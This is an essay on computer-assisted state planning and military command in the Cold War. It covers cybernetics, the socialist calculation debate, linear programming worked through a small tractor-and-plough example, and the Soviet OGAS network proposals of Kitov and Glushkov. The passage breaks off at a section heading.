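# State planning by computer: OGAS, Cybersyn, Cold War command systems, and what they show about delegating decisions to machines

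## What was to be handed to machines, and how delegation is measured

Between the late 1950s and the end of the Cold War, several governments tried to hand part of their economic planning or military command to computers. Soviet scientists proposed national computer networks to manage the whole economy; the best known was OGAS, the All-State Automated System. In a project called Cybersyn, Chile's government collected figures from its nationalised factories by telex between 1971 and 1973 and ran them through a computer. Chinese missile scientists projected their country's population by computer, and the leadership used the results to argue for a one-child limit. The United States and the Soviet Union both used computers to watch for bombers and missiles, and Soviet engineers built Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

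Some of these projects were barely built, while others ran for decades. Comparing them requires a few terms, starting with those of the theory most of the planners had in mind.

### Cybernetics and feedback

Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. Feedback means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. It needs no weather forecast or model of the house, because an open window and a room full of guests both move the temperature away from the setting, and the thermostat corrects for either. But its thermometer must be accurate and quick. If the reading is an hour old, the heating will still be running long after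 the room is warm enough.

Wiener and a group of engineers, physiologists and social scientists thought the same account applied far beyond heating. As the historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), they treated machines, living bodies and societies as control systems that pursue goals, send signals and learn from the results. The shared vocabulary let specialists borrow each other's mathematics, but it also hid large differences in kind and scale, such as those between a thermostat and a national economy. Wiener himself was wary of using these ideas on society, and warned that automation had great possibilities for good and for evil.

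### From pseudoscience to Party programme

The Soviet press was hostile at first. In January 1950 *Time* put an American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover, and in May Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, replied with an article mocking "thinking machines". According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Agapov had not read Wiener and knew only what was in the magazine. Other writers took his article as a signal from above and elaborated on it. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn workers into extensions of the machine. In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012), Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and treats the campaign as routine anti-Americanism that had little to do with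 the theory itself.

Meanwhile the military was building computers in secret, and the rehabilitation of cybernetics began there. Anatoly Kitov, an engineer and colonel, found a copy of Wiener's book in a classified library in 1952 and decided the press was wrong about it. He wrote a defence with two mathematicians, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev held a senior post in the nuclear weapons programme. Party officials did not object but wanted some public lectures first to prepare people for it. The journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had printed some of the harshest attacks, published the article in August 1955.

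Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev changed Wiener's theory when they imported it. Wiener's model device was the servomechanism, a self-correcting machine like a thermostat. They replaced it with the digital computer, as a general regulator for control systems of any kind. Peters notes that the Russian word for cybernetics is still close to a synonym for computing. As a result of the change, a Soviet official who called for better control of the economy now seemed to be calling for computers, which I would guess the three men half intended.

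In October 1961 the Twenty-Second Party Congress adopted a new programme that called for the wide use of cybernetics, computers and control systems in industry, planning, accounting, statistics and management. A year later Aksel Berg, the admiral and engineer who chaired the Academy of Sciences' Council on Cybernetics, set up in 1959, promised that such machines would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". Peters suggests that part of the appeal was political, because officials saw a way to keep comprehensive control without Stalin's violence, and scientists saw a mathematical language that ideologues would find hard to police. The programme gave both groups official support for arguing their case, but it committed nobody to building anything, and according to Gerovitch most government officials stayed sceptical.

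### How a command economy makes a plan

In a command economy, state agencies rather than market prices determine what each enterprise produces and receives. The central agency in the Soviet Union was Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. Ministries, each in charge of an industry, stood between Gosplan and the factories, except from 1957 to 1965, when regional economic councils did most of the ministries' work.

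Linz, in *Material Balances*, divides the yearly round into three stages. Planners sent provisional targets, or "control figures", down to the enterprises. The enterprises sent back lists of the inputs they would need to meet them. Planners then tried to make the two sides agree, so that for each product:

output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Planners compared the supply of a product with the needs for it on a sheet called a material balance. *Reports Submitted to the United Nations Inter-Regional Seminar on Planning Techniques* (Kurski, Efimov and colleagues, 1964) reproduces the blank form. One side lists production, imports and opening stocks. The other lists the needs of factories, building sites, shops and exporters, along with state reserves and closing stocks. Gosplan drew up about 750 of these sheets for the most important products. When a product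 was in short supply, planners could raise its output target, move investment towards it or cut somebody's allocation.

Each balance depends on others. Machine-building uses metal, making metal takes electricity, generating electricity takes boiler fuel, and boiler fuel comes partly from the same oil as engine fuel. A planner who raised the target for tractors therefore had to reopen the sheets for steel, power and oil, and then perhaps the sheet for mining machinery, which would require more steel. Planners working by hand had time to follow only some of these links before the plan year began.

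Soviet planning took a great deal of clerical work. According to Yevenko's *Planning in the U.S.S.R*, a Moscow textbook of about 1960, the country employed about two million bookkeepers, accountants and statisticians and had more than 200,000 state enterprises to keep track of. Yevenko concedes that the balance for the whole economy took so many months to prepare that its practical use was greatly reduced, and that planners could not draw up some of the tables of flows between industries without better equipment. Kushnirsky (1982) reports that the central plan covered about 4,000 products in 1963–64. A reform cut the number to around 2,700 by the end of the decade, but by 1981 it had returned to its earlier level. Gerovitch, writing in Nautilus, puts the number of documents in circulation at roughly four billion a year in the early 1970s.

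Yevenko's book puts the cost of a million operations at 40 kopeks on a computer and 2,600 roubles on an electric calculating machine, a ratio of 6,500 to one. The book is official literature and a better guide to what planners hoped for than to what they got, but there is no reason to doubt that arithmetic without computers was slow and expensive.

Besides the arithmetic, planners had to deal with inaccurate figures. Linz notes that bonuses for meeting the target could reach 60 per cent of a month's wage, so managers ordered more inputs than they needed and understated what their plants could make. A computer would balance these figures faster but would not make them more accurate.

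### Five levels of delegation

"Handing planning to computers" could mean anything from printing payslips to issuing orders. A five-level scale distinguishes these meanings. One example is the decision of how to divide a month's rolled steel when factories have asked for more than the mills can make.

1. The machine reports. It adds up the requests and shows that they exceed supply by a tenth. Officials do everything else.
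2. The machine proposes. It prints several ways of sharing out the shortfall, and officials pick one, or none.
3. The machine decides subject to human approval. It settles on one allocation, which has no force until an official signs it.
4. The machine acts unless a human stops it. The allocation goes to the mills on Friday, and an official has until then to block it.
5. The machine acts alone. The allocation goes out, and nobody has the power or the time to block it.

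The program may be identical at levels 3, 4 and 5. The levels differ in who can stop the order and in what happens if nobody acts. At level 3 the steel is held, while at level 4 it is released. The level depends on authority and has little to do with computing power. A thermostat is at level 5 without any computer, while the electronic computer at the Rostov agricultural machinery works, which Yevenko presents as a success, calculated wages, stocks and production costs and was at level 1. Yevenko hoped that computers at Gosplan would work out variants of the plan for planners to choose from, which is still only level 2.

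Buying more machines therefore need not move a government up the scale. *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert, 1980), a US Army student paper drawn from the Soviet press, relays the complaint that plant managers wanted computers as status symbols and then had little wish to use them. Newspaper complaints are better evidence of what annoyed reformers than of how common the habit was. But managers had reasons to hold back. CIA analysts who studied integrated factory systems expected resistance from upper management, who might fear losing control, and from the managers below them, who might fear a new round of centralisation. Gerovitch writes that the Soviet government's push for computerised management across the economy in the 1970s left the balance of power unchanged.

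The scale applies to single decisions, not whole systems. For example, an air-defence computer can track aircraft on its own but leave the decision to fire to an officer. The formal level also doesn't always match the practice. An officer who has seconds to approve, and has never known the machine to be wrong, may approve everything. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence automation bias, and it can turn a level 3 arrangement into something close to level 5. Staff also sometimes quietly ignore a machine whose orders are officially binding.

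### Competitive pressure

A government may move up the delegation scale even if it does not much like the machine, because a rival has delegated decisions or its own officials believe the rival is about to. This incentive is called competitive pressure.

Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had often denounced other people's mathematics, gave an early example in a Moscow lecture of 1954, the first public defence of cybernetics by a Party ideologue. Kolman argued that the West was paying for institutes, congresses and journals on the subject, and that it would be a mistake to suppose the enemy spent such sums on nonsense. In this passage, which Peters quotes, he gives no evidence about what cybernetics could do. He relies only on the rival's spending, so his argument fails if the rival is mistaken, or is spending only because it has made the same inference about somebody else.

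Soviet weapons designers in 1950 faced a real American lead, since American computers were already running, but the Soviet lead that worried Washington in October 1962 was only perceived. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole complexes of industries with "self-teaching computers". According to Gerovitch in Baltic Worlds, the Moscow institute that was supposed to design the national system opened in 1963, received its first computer in 1967, and had to install it in a local high school.

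Officials act on what they believe, so a rival's lead affects their decisions in the same way whether it is real or imagined. Better intelligence can later dispel the lead only if it is imagined. An imagined lead can also become real, because if one government delegates decisions to machines in response to an imaginary system, its rival then faces a real one. That did not happen in 1962, when Kennedy's science adviser set up a panel of experts that lapsed after the president's death.

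### The cases and the evidence

The table lists the cases by date. For the Soviet networks, it follows Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, which describes numerous failed attempts over thirty years.

| Case | Country | Years | What the machine was to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE air defence | United States | 1958 to the early 1980s | Combine radar reports, track aircraft and guide interceptors |
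| National network plans, including OGAS | Soviet Union | 1959–1989 | Gather economic data nationwide and help manage the economy |
| Missile early warning | United States and Soviet Union | From about 1960 | Report an incoming missile attack |
| ASU (separate automated management systems) | Soviet Union | 1960s–1980s | Handle accounts, stocks and plans for one factory or ministry |
| Cybersyn | Chile | 1971–1973 | Monitor nationalised industry and flag trouble |
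| Population projections | China | Late 1970s to 1980 | Calculate future population at different birth rates |
| Perimeter | Soviet Union | From the mid-1980s | Pass a launch order to missile silos after the loss of the leadership |

These cases left different kinds of evidence. Archives hold drafts, minutes and refusals, so they are good for dates and for who blocked what, but poor on anything officials preferred not to write down. Memoirs and interviews fill some of that gap, usually decades late and often from people whose project lost. Incident reports can show minute by minute what a system signalled and what its operators did, though only for alarms that somebody investigated and made public. Experimenters, unlike historians, can put the same decision to many people while changing a single condition, but their subjects are not responsible for a real country.

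Seven rows are too few to support a rate or a percentage, and they are not independent, since the Soviet Union appears in four of them and each superpower built its warning systems in response to the other's missiles. A single case can still refute a claim that something always happens, and a well-documented one can show how an outcome came about. Peters is stricter, arguing that nobody can call Soviet cybernetics a success or a failure without knowing how the country would have fared without it. That seems right for the large question of whether computers could have rescued the Soviet economy, but we can still find out who refused to approve a network, in which year, and on what stated grounds.

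## Theory: could a computer plan an economy?

Decades before anyone proposed a planning network, economists were arguing about whether central planning could work even in principle. Their dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, was about what planners lacked. A computer can supply only some of the things the economists named.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which argued that rational calculation is impossible when the state owns all the means of production. Suppose a ministry can build a bridge with either 500 tonnes of steel or 2,000 tonnes of cement and more labour. Engineers can confirm that both designs would stand, but they cannot compare tonnes of steel with tonnes of cement. In a market economy, they would compare the costs in money. When the state owns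 every steelworks and cement plant, nobody really buys or sells steel or cement, so neither has a price that reflects what other users would give for it. Mises was answering Otto Neurath, who had defended central planning. Mises argued that planners lacked a common unit for calculation, so more clerks would not have helped.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every material and machine, and managers treat those prices as fixed when they choose what to make and how. The board then raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up. Because it works by feedback, it needs no model of any factory. By the 1960s Lange thought computers had made the trials unnecessary, and he considered the market itself an old-fashioned computing device.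 He said that if he were rewriting his essay, he would answer his critics "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

One of those critics was Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague from Vienna. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek conceded that if planners knew every resource, every production method and everybody's preferences, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that they could ever know these things. A shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a storekeeper knows of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Much of this knowledge goes unrecorded, and a good deal of it would be out of date by the time a ministry read it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a recent reading of the essay, lists reaction time as a separate problem from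 collecting the facts. In Hayek's view, prices avoid both problems. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise on it, though few of them have heard of the mine.

Lange's computer, which would solve the equations in a second, does not meet this objection, because somebody has to supply the numbers first. His older scheme does better, since a board that watches only shortages doesn't need to know how each factory works. Hayek had objected to that scheme in 1940, arguing that a board would fix prices for broad classes of goods and revise them too seldom. His objection is about how offices behave, which is hard to settle by theory alone.

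### Kantorovich's method in one small plan

Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, came to the question through practical production problems. In 1939 he published a method now called linear programming. It finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are proportional to quantities, so that twice as many tractors need exactly twice as much steel.

Suppose a planner has 100 units of steel and 80 of labour. A tractor takes 2 of steel and 1 of labour, and a plough takes 1 of each. The planner counts a tractor as worth 3 and a plough as worth 2. With T tractors and P ploughs, the problem is:

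maximise 3T + 2P, subject to 2T + P ≤ 100 (steel) and T + P ≤ 80 (labour)

A planner who makes only ploughs can make 80 before the labour runs out, which leaves 20 units of steel idle and gives a plan worth 160. Replacing one plough with one tractor takes one more unit of steel but no more labour, and adds 1 to the value. The planner can do this 20 times before the steel runs out, which gives 20 tractors, 60 ploughs and a value of 180. Making another tractor would then mean giving up two ploughs, which would lower the value by 1, so the planner stops.

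| Plan | Steel used | Labour used | Value if a tractor is worth 3 | Value if a tractor is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ploughs | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 tractors, 60 ploughs | 100 | 80 | **180** | 220 |
| 50 tractors | 100 | 50 | 150 | **250** |

The three plans in the table are corners, meaning that each reaches as many limits as possible at once. Some corner is always among the best plans, so a search only needs to consider corners. The American mathematician George Dantzig used this fact in the simplex method, which he developed for the US Air Force. The method moves from corner to corner, as the planner just did, until no step improves the plan.

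The method also gives each resource a price. With 101 units of steel, the best plan is 21 tractors and 59 ploughs, worth 181. With 81 units of labour, it is 19 tractors and 62 ploughs, also worth 181. One more unit of either resource therefore adds 1 to the plan's value, and this gain is the resource's shadow price. At those prices a tractor costs 2 + 1 = 3 and a plough costs 1 + 1 = 2, exactly what each is worth. A harrow that takes 1 unit of steel and 2 of labour would cost 3, so if it is worth only 2.5, a manager can reject it without seeing the rest of the plan. Shadow prices make it possible to compare steel with cement without a market, so Mises was wrong that only markets can produce such numbers.

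However, the shadow prices depend on the worths the planner chose, 3 for a tractor and 2 for a plough. If the planner raises a tractor's worth to 5, the best plan becomes 50 tractors and no ploughs. The shadow price of steel is then 2.5 and that of labour is zero, because 30 units of labour stand idle. The best plan stays at 20 tractors and 60 ploughs for any tractor worth between 2 and 4, but just above 4 it includes no ploughs. An official who raises that worth from 3.9 to 4.1 therefore ends plough production, and the computer only works out the consequences of that choice.

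Kantorovich avoided the need for weights by having planners fix the proportions of the goods, then asking for as many sets as possible. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains this method in an essay on Soviet planning, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). In the small plan, three ploughs to a tractor again gives 20 tractors and 60 ploughs, while one to one gives 33 of each. Shalizi considers the method clever but doesn't think it solves the problem, because somebody still has to choose the proportions.

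### How much computing a whole economy would take

Shalizi's estimate for a whole country starts with the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983, down to types of ball-bearing. Gosplan's central plan covered a few thousand of them. Commercial software in 2012 could handle 12 million variables in minutes on a desktop computer. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan has to treat each good in each place as a separate variable. With only a thousand places, that makes 12 billion variables.

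The best guarantee he cites for the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of variables, m the number of limits and ε the error the planner will accept. If the limits grow along with the variables, the total grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could do the 12-million-variable problem in one second. The national plan would still take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

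The thousand-year estimate depends mostly on the exponent. With an exponent of 2.5, the calculation would take about a year, and with 1.5, about nine hours. Theorists have lowered the guaranteed exponent to roughly 2.4 since 2012, though everyday software does not use their methods. The formula is also an upper bound, as Shalizi acknowledges. It applies even to the hardest problem of a given size, and planning an economy may be easier.

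He considers the obvious short cuts and finds that they don't help much. Accepting a rougher answer saves little because the work depends only on the logarithm of the error, so going from one part in a million to one part in a thousand just halves it. Computing only the prices, and leaving quantities to managers, is as hard as computing the whole plan, as far as anyone knew. Splitting the economy into independent pieces would save an enormous amount of time, but the pieces aren't independent because every industry needs labour. He remarks that if planners ignored the connections and let each computer optimise its own piece, each computer would behave very much like a firm.

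Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have argued against Hayek since the early 1990s. They answer the objection that an economy is too large to compute by arguing that most products are not used to make most others. Toothpaste, for example, is not an input to tractors. A full input-output table for 12 million products would have 144 trillion entries, one for each possible pair of product and input. If each product directly needs, say, 200 others, only 2.4 billion entries are nonzero, and a computer can skip the rest.

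The computer then works in rounds. Suppose the tractor and plough factories need 100 units of steel, and steelworks use a fifth of a unit of steel for every unit they make. The steelworks must make the 100, plus 20 to make the 100, plus 4 to make the 20, and so on towards a total of 125. Each round follows every link in the table once, and the corrections soon become too small to matter. Gosplan's staff tried to do this by hand with their material balances. At 2.4 billion multiplications a round, a modern computer would finish in minutes. The method still works when labour is included, because labour adds only one entry per product.

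The two sides are partly solving different problems. Given a list of final goods and one way of making each product, working in rounds produces a *consistent* plan, which shows how much of everything the country must produce. Shalizi's estimate is for finding the *best* plan, which requires choosing among methods and places. Mostly empty tables speed up that search too, but there is no general guarantee of how much. Cockshott and Cottrell seem right about consistency, which Gosplan struggled to achieve every year. A thousand years is probably too pessimistic a forecast for finding the best plan, though nobody has shown that the true figure is short.

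Both calculations also assume that inputs rise in proportion to output, which is often false in real production. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway whether it carries one passenger or a hundred, and a plan cannot include a tenth of a flight. Fixed costs like these are very common, and Shalizi notes that no general-purpose method handles them efficiently. This is the strongest form of the computational objection, and a sparse table does not remove it.

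### The algorithm of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it among several results on linear programming from the same day. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that linear programming can be solved in weakly polynomial time. This means that the number of arithmetic steps stays within a fixed power of the problem's size, but that size includes the number of digits in the data. If the planner's steel supply is 100.0374 instead of 100, the method may need more additions and multiplications, and on longer numbers.

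The number of steps a strongly polynomial algorithm takes depends only on how many products and limits there are. The ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of open questions was whether such an algorithm existed. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) settled it only for problems with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, of the table. That covers the tractor plan but not the plan for any real economy.

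A planner would gain little from the new algorithm. Economic statistics are seldom accurate beyond three or four digits, so long numbers were not the obstacle to planning. In Shalizi's formula, accuracy enters only through the logarithm, which was already the smallest term, and his estimate of a thousand years comes from the number of variables. A polynomial bound can also be large, since a step count that grows as the tenth power of n is still polynomial.

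Linear programming was also fast in practice long before anyone could prove that it had to be. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that the simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for supply-chain decisions, nearly eighty years after Dantzig devised it, and quotes Huiberts as saying that "nobody's seen it not be fast". In another result of 24 November, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which means that a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Huiberts thinks the disproof has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power of 10^19 dimensions, and working software uses tricks that the theorem does not cover, such as slightly shifting the limits.

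### False figures and chosen goals

Even an algorithm that ran instantly would need data. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post drawn from books on Soviet planning, repeats one researcher's complaint that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning the data and only 10 per cent modelling. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but the problem is common in statistical work.

Deliberate misreporting does more harm than untidy data, as the small plan shows. Suppose the manager of the tractor works wants spare steel to protect the bonus, and reports that a tractor takes 3 units of steel when it takes 2. The computer now recommends 10 tractors and 70 ploughs. The works receives 30 units of steel, uses 20 and hides 10, and its target is half what it would have been. The country gets a plan worth 170 instead of 180. The shadow price of steel falls to 0.5 and that of labour rises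 to 1.5, so a planner looking for the bottleneck would send more workers, although steel and labour are actually equally scarce.

Planners cannot detect the false report from the output, because the plan balances on the figures supplied. They could compare one tractor factory with another, but managers across an industry had the same reason to pad their requests. Shalizi points out that mathematicians can allow for random errors, at least on average, but have no good way to handle lying.

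Choosing a goal for the plan is a separate difficulty. A firm can rank its plans by profit, but a planning office sets the prices from which it would calculate the whole economy's profit, so it cannot use profit in the same way. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, such as more housing and fewer tanks, but Shalizi argues that officials would then have to fill in millions of details, which involve values as much as the summary does. A dictator would have the same problem, since nobody has real preferences about 12 million products. People also misjudge what they want, so even a plan that everyone had agreed on would need correcting according to what sold and what did not.

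None of this makes market prices neutral, as Shalizi forcefully argues. A market also has built-in weights, which favour the wishes of people with money.

### Does AI revive central planning?

Machine learning has reopened the debate over Hayek's main objection to planning, that people on the spot have knowledge planners lack. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection and so favours central control, first of all inside firms.

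Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. How hard a manager tries depends on what they expect to get from the bargaining, and therefore on who owns the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the group could form. This gives a weight of one half to what a manager's effort adds when the manager works alone, one sixth to what it adds with headquarters alone, and one third to what it adds in the whole group.

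If headquarters owns the cafés, managers lose the half, because a manager without a café can earn nothing alone. But the sixth grows by a factor λ, which measures how much more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of that effort's productivity that a manager with a café keeps when working without headquarters. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

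λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 60 per cent more productive. Ownership never weakens headquarters' own incentive, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership the better arrangement.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that a manager cannot pass on what they know about the neighbourhood. If the café is worthless without that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning it, and under its ownership the manager loses the incentive to learn, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this by turning unwritten knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters process far more of it than a human office could. At Walmart, for example, analysts in Arkansas may now know more from till records about what a town buys than its shopkeepers do. Once headquarters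 can acquire the knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at Toronto, replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move the other way, from headquarters to local owners. He notes that much of a franchise's unwritten skill, in marketing or supply chains, is at headquarters, while the manual already covers the local decisions. An AI system that taught those skills to a restaurant owner would make the franchise less necessary. He also expects AI to spread as widely as personal computers did, and doubts that a model of the firm supports conclusions about command economies.

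Those doubts seem justified, and a follower of Hayek could take them further. The output in the model already has a money value, which comes from customers who could have bought something else. Walmart's till records are useful for the same reason, because they show what people chose at prices that competitors helped to set. A national headquarters would have no market outside itself to learn from, so Mises's problem would return. Incentives are another problem. AI can copy what a shopkeeper knew last year, but somebody still has to find out what has changed since, and managers have less reason to keep learning if the centre takes over whatever they learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect centralisation to discourage people from investing in their own skills.

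Whether AI could also do that finding out is an open question, and the possibility is harder to dismiss than it was in 1945. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, though markets have usually been better at innovating and reacting to rapid change. He expects even benign centralisation to have economic and political drawbacks. Simulations have not settled the question. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares different institutions as algorithms but leaves out discovery. It describes a stronger test, in which planners and firms could search for new technologies, make irreversible investments and learn from failures.

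### Officials are missing from the models

None of these theories includes an official who could lose from a decision. In Lange's scheme, the board adjusts prices because that is its job. In Kantorovich's, somebody supplies honest figures and then carries out the resulting plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have the parties choose together, at the start, who will own what. Nobody in their model has a reason to block the most productive arrangement, because it leaves the most to share.

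A Soviet official who allocated steel had influence because factories had to ask him for it. If a program set the price of steel at 1 and any factory could buy at that price, the official would lose that influence, even if the country gained. Linear programming by itself only reaches level 2 of the delegation scale, where the computer proposes a plan. Going higher requires a decision by people who would lose authority. Soviet ministers faced that decision when Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network that would have taken over part of their work.

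## The archival record: why OGAS was never approved

Anatoly Kitov, the colonel who had helped to rehabilitate cybernetics, proposed a national network before Glushkov did. He asked the leadership for one in 1959 and lost his post over it. The surviving letters, memoirs and histories show fairly clearly who blocked each proposal, but less clearly why. The account of the best-known episode, in the Kremlin in 1970, comes largely from Glushkov's memory.

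### Kitov's Red Book

Kitov founded the Defence Ministry's first computing centre in 1954. According to a survey of his work on computer-museum.ru, he described a state network of computing centres in a 1958 popular brochure. In January 1959 he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader, proposing to move economic management away from "manual and personal forms". Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, reports that the letter reached Leonid Brezhnev and that a commission under Aksel Berg then drafted a resolution on making and using more computers. The leadership approved the resolution.

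That autumn Kitov sent a second document, a top-secret report of about 200 pages that became known as the Red Book. It proposed that the Defence Ministry build one network of large computing centres to serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. The Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States, but Kitov argued that a few powerful centres with reliable military staff could get more work out of each machine. He also sharply criticised the ministry for being slow to adopt computers.

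The Central Committee sent the document to the Defence Ministry, so the ministry judged a complaint about itself. A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky rejected the plan. The Party expelled Kitov, and he lost his post at the computing centre in June 1960, according to a colleague's memoir on computer-museum.ru.

Malinovsky thinks that officials, above all in the Defence Ministry, feared losing power. That is plausible, but the Party had not forbidden the idea of a network. In September 1960, three months after it punished Kitov, its main journal, *Kommunist*, printed an article by Kitov, Berg and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov that argued for a civilian version of his plan, a national network of computing centres. Kitov's offence was probably that he had attacked a powerful ministry and asked for a share of its computers.

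The article's history comes from Shilov and Kitov (2021), in *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, a collection of essays and documents. Kitov's son is one of the collection's editors, and one of its stated aims is to restore credit to Kitov that others had given to different scientists. For example, it denies that the cyberneticist Igor Poletaev helped write the Red Book. But it agrees about the rejection and the punishment with Malinovsky, whose hero was Glushkov and who had no reason to flatter Kitov.

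### Glushkov's design, 1962–64

Viktor Glushkov was a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. He dictated his account of OGAS in hospital in January 1982, less than three weeks before he died, and Malinovsky published it. It begins in November 1962, when Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, took Glushkov to see Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister. Kosygin approved the outline, and the government set up a commission and made Glushkov its chair. Its members included the economist Nikolai Fedorenko and the head of the Central Statistical Administration, Starovsky.

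The post let Glushkov visit any ministry and sit in a corner watching officials make decisions. He spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, and in 1963 he went to at least a hundred factories, mines and farms.

The economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students already had a simpler plan for large state computing centres in the main cities, where officials would bring their problems, run the calculations and take the results home. Glushkov considered this inadequate because his institute had already sent measurements by radio from buoys in the Atlantic straight to a computer in Kiev. He wanted officials to use distant computers from their own offices.

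His draft described a network with two tiers. About 100 main centres in large industrial cities would exchange data over high-capacity lines, fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly on to one in Moscow. Below them, about 20,000 local centres would collect the figures. Some would belong to large enterprises and ministries, and others would serve groups of small enterprises. The data would go into a shared bank that a user could consult from anywhere in the network after an automatic identity check. A planner in Moscow could look up how much steel a factory in Kharkov had in stock without waiting for the factory to report to its ministry and the ministry to report to Gosplan.

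Glushkov added a set of mathematical models for managing the economy, which the network would supply with data. He also wanted electronic money, with electronic receipts replacing cash, according to New East Digital Archive. Keldysh accepted everything else but advised him to leave the money out because it would cause controversy and the models could work without it. Glushkov wrote separately to the Central Committee about electronic money, and the Committee discussed his letter several times without reaching a decision.

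The preliminary budget was 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans. Glushkov expected the first 5 billion to return slightly more than 5 billion within five years, so that the early stages would pay for the later ones. He estimated the total return after fifteen years at no less than 100 billion, which he called conservative, but he gave no calculation. He also told Kosygin that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it involved industry, trade, planning and administration at once. It is hard to see how anyone could have forecast a fivefold return on such a complicated project.

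### How much would OGAS have decided?

The network and its data bank were at level 1 of the delegation scale, where the machine reports. The economic models would have raised the system to level 2, where the machine proposes a plan and officials choose. In a passage of his introduction reprinted by e-flux, Peters describes a system that would manage the economy's information "under the guidance of the Politburo", the Party's ruling committee, and in collaboration with workers, managers and planners. Neither his description nor Glushkov's includes a computer issuing orders that nobody could stop.

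Glushkov's work in factories suggests that he would have been cautious about using computers for decisions above the factory level. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, the fullest transcript of his hospital dictation, published separately from Malinovsky's book, describes an early experiment with a Bessemer converter, a furnace that makes steel by blowing air through molten iron. A melt took 12 to 14 minutes, but testing a sample took 30 to 40, and the furnace stood idle during the test. Operators who wanted steel with 0.3 per cent carbon tended to stop early, test it, and blow again. Glushkov's institute had sensor readings sent by telegraph to its computer in Kiev, which advised the operator when to stop, and output rose by at least 10 per cent.

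The operator still turned the controls. Glushkov explains that no director would let an unfamiliar machine run something so expensive, because somebody would have to answer for a loss of tens of millions of roubles if the steel froze in the converter. He therefore kept the computer at level 2, although it might have been able to operate the furnace itself.

According to Glushkov, the commission removed the whole economic part of his draft, and officials burned it because it was secret. His institute could not keep a copy and could not later reconstruct it. That part contained the models, so it would have shown how much decision-making OGAS was meant to automate, and any estimate of this has to allow for its loss.

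Still, a system at level 1 could take influence away from people. Officials who controlled the only route by which figures reached Moscow could delay them, make them look better or trade them for favours. A shared data bank would have made no decisions, but it would have ended these practices.

### Six years of revisions

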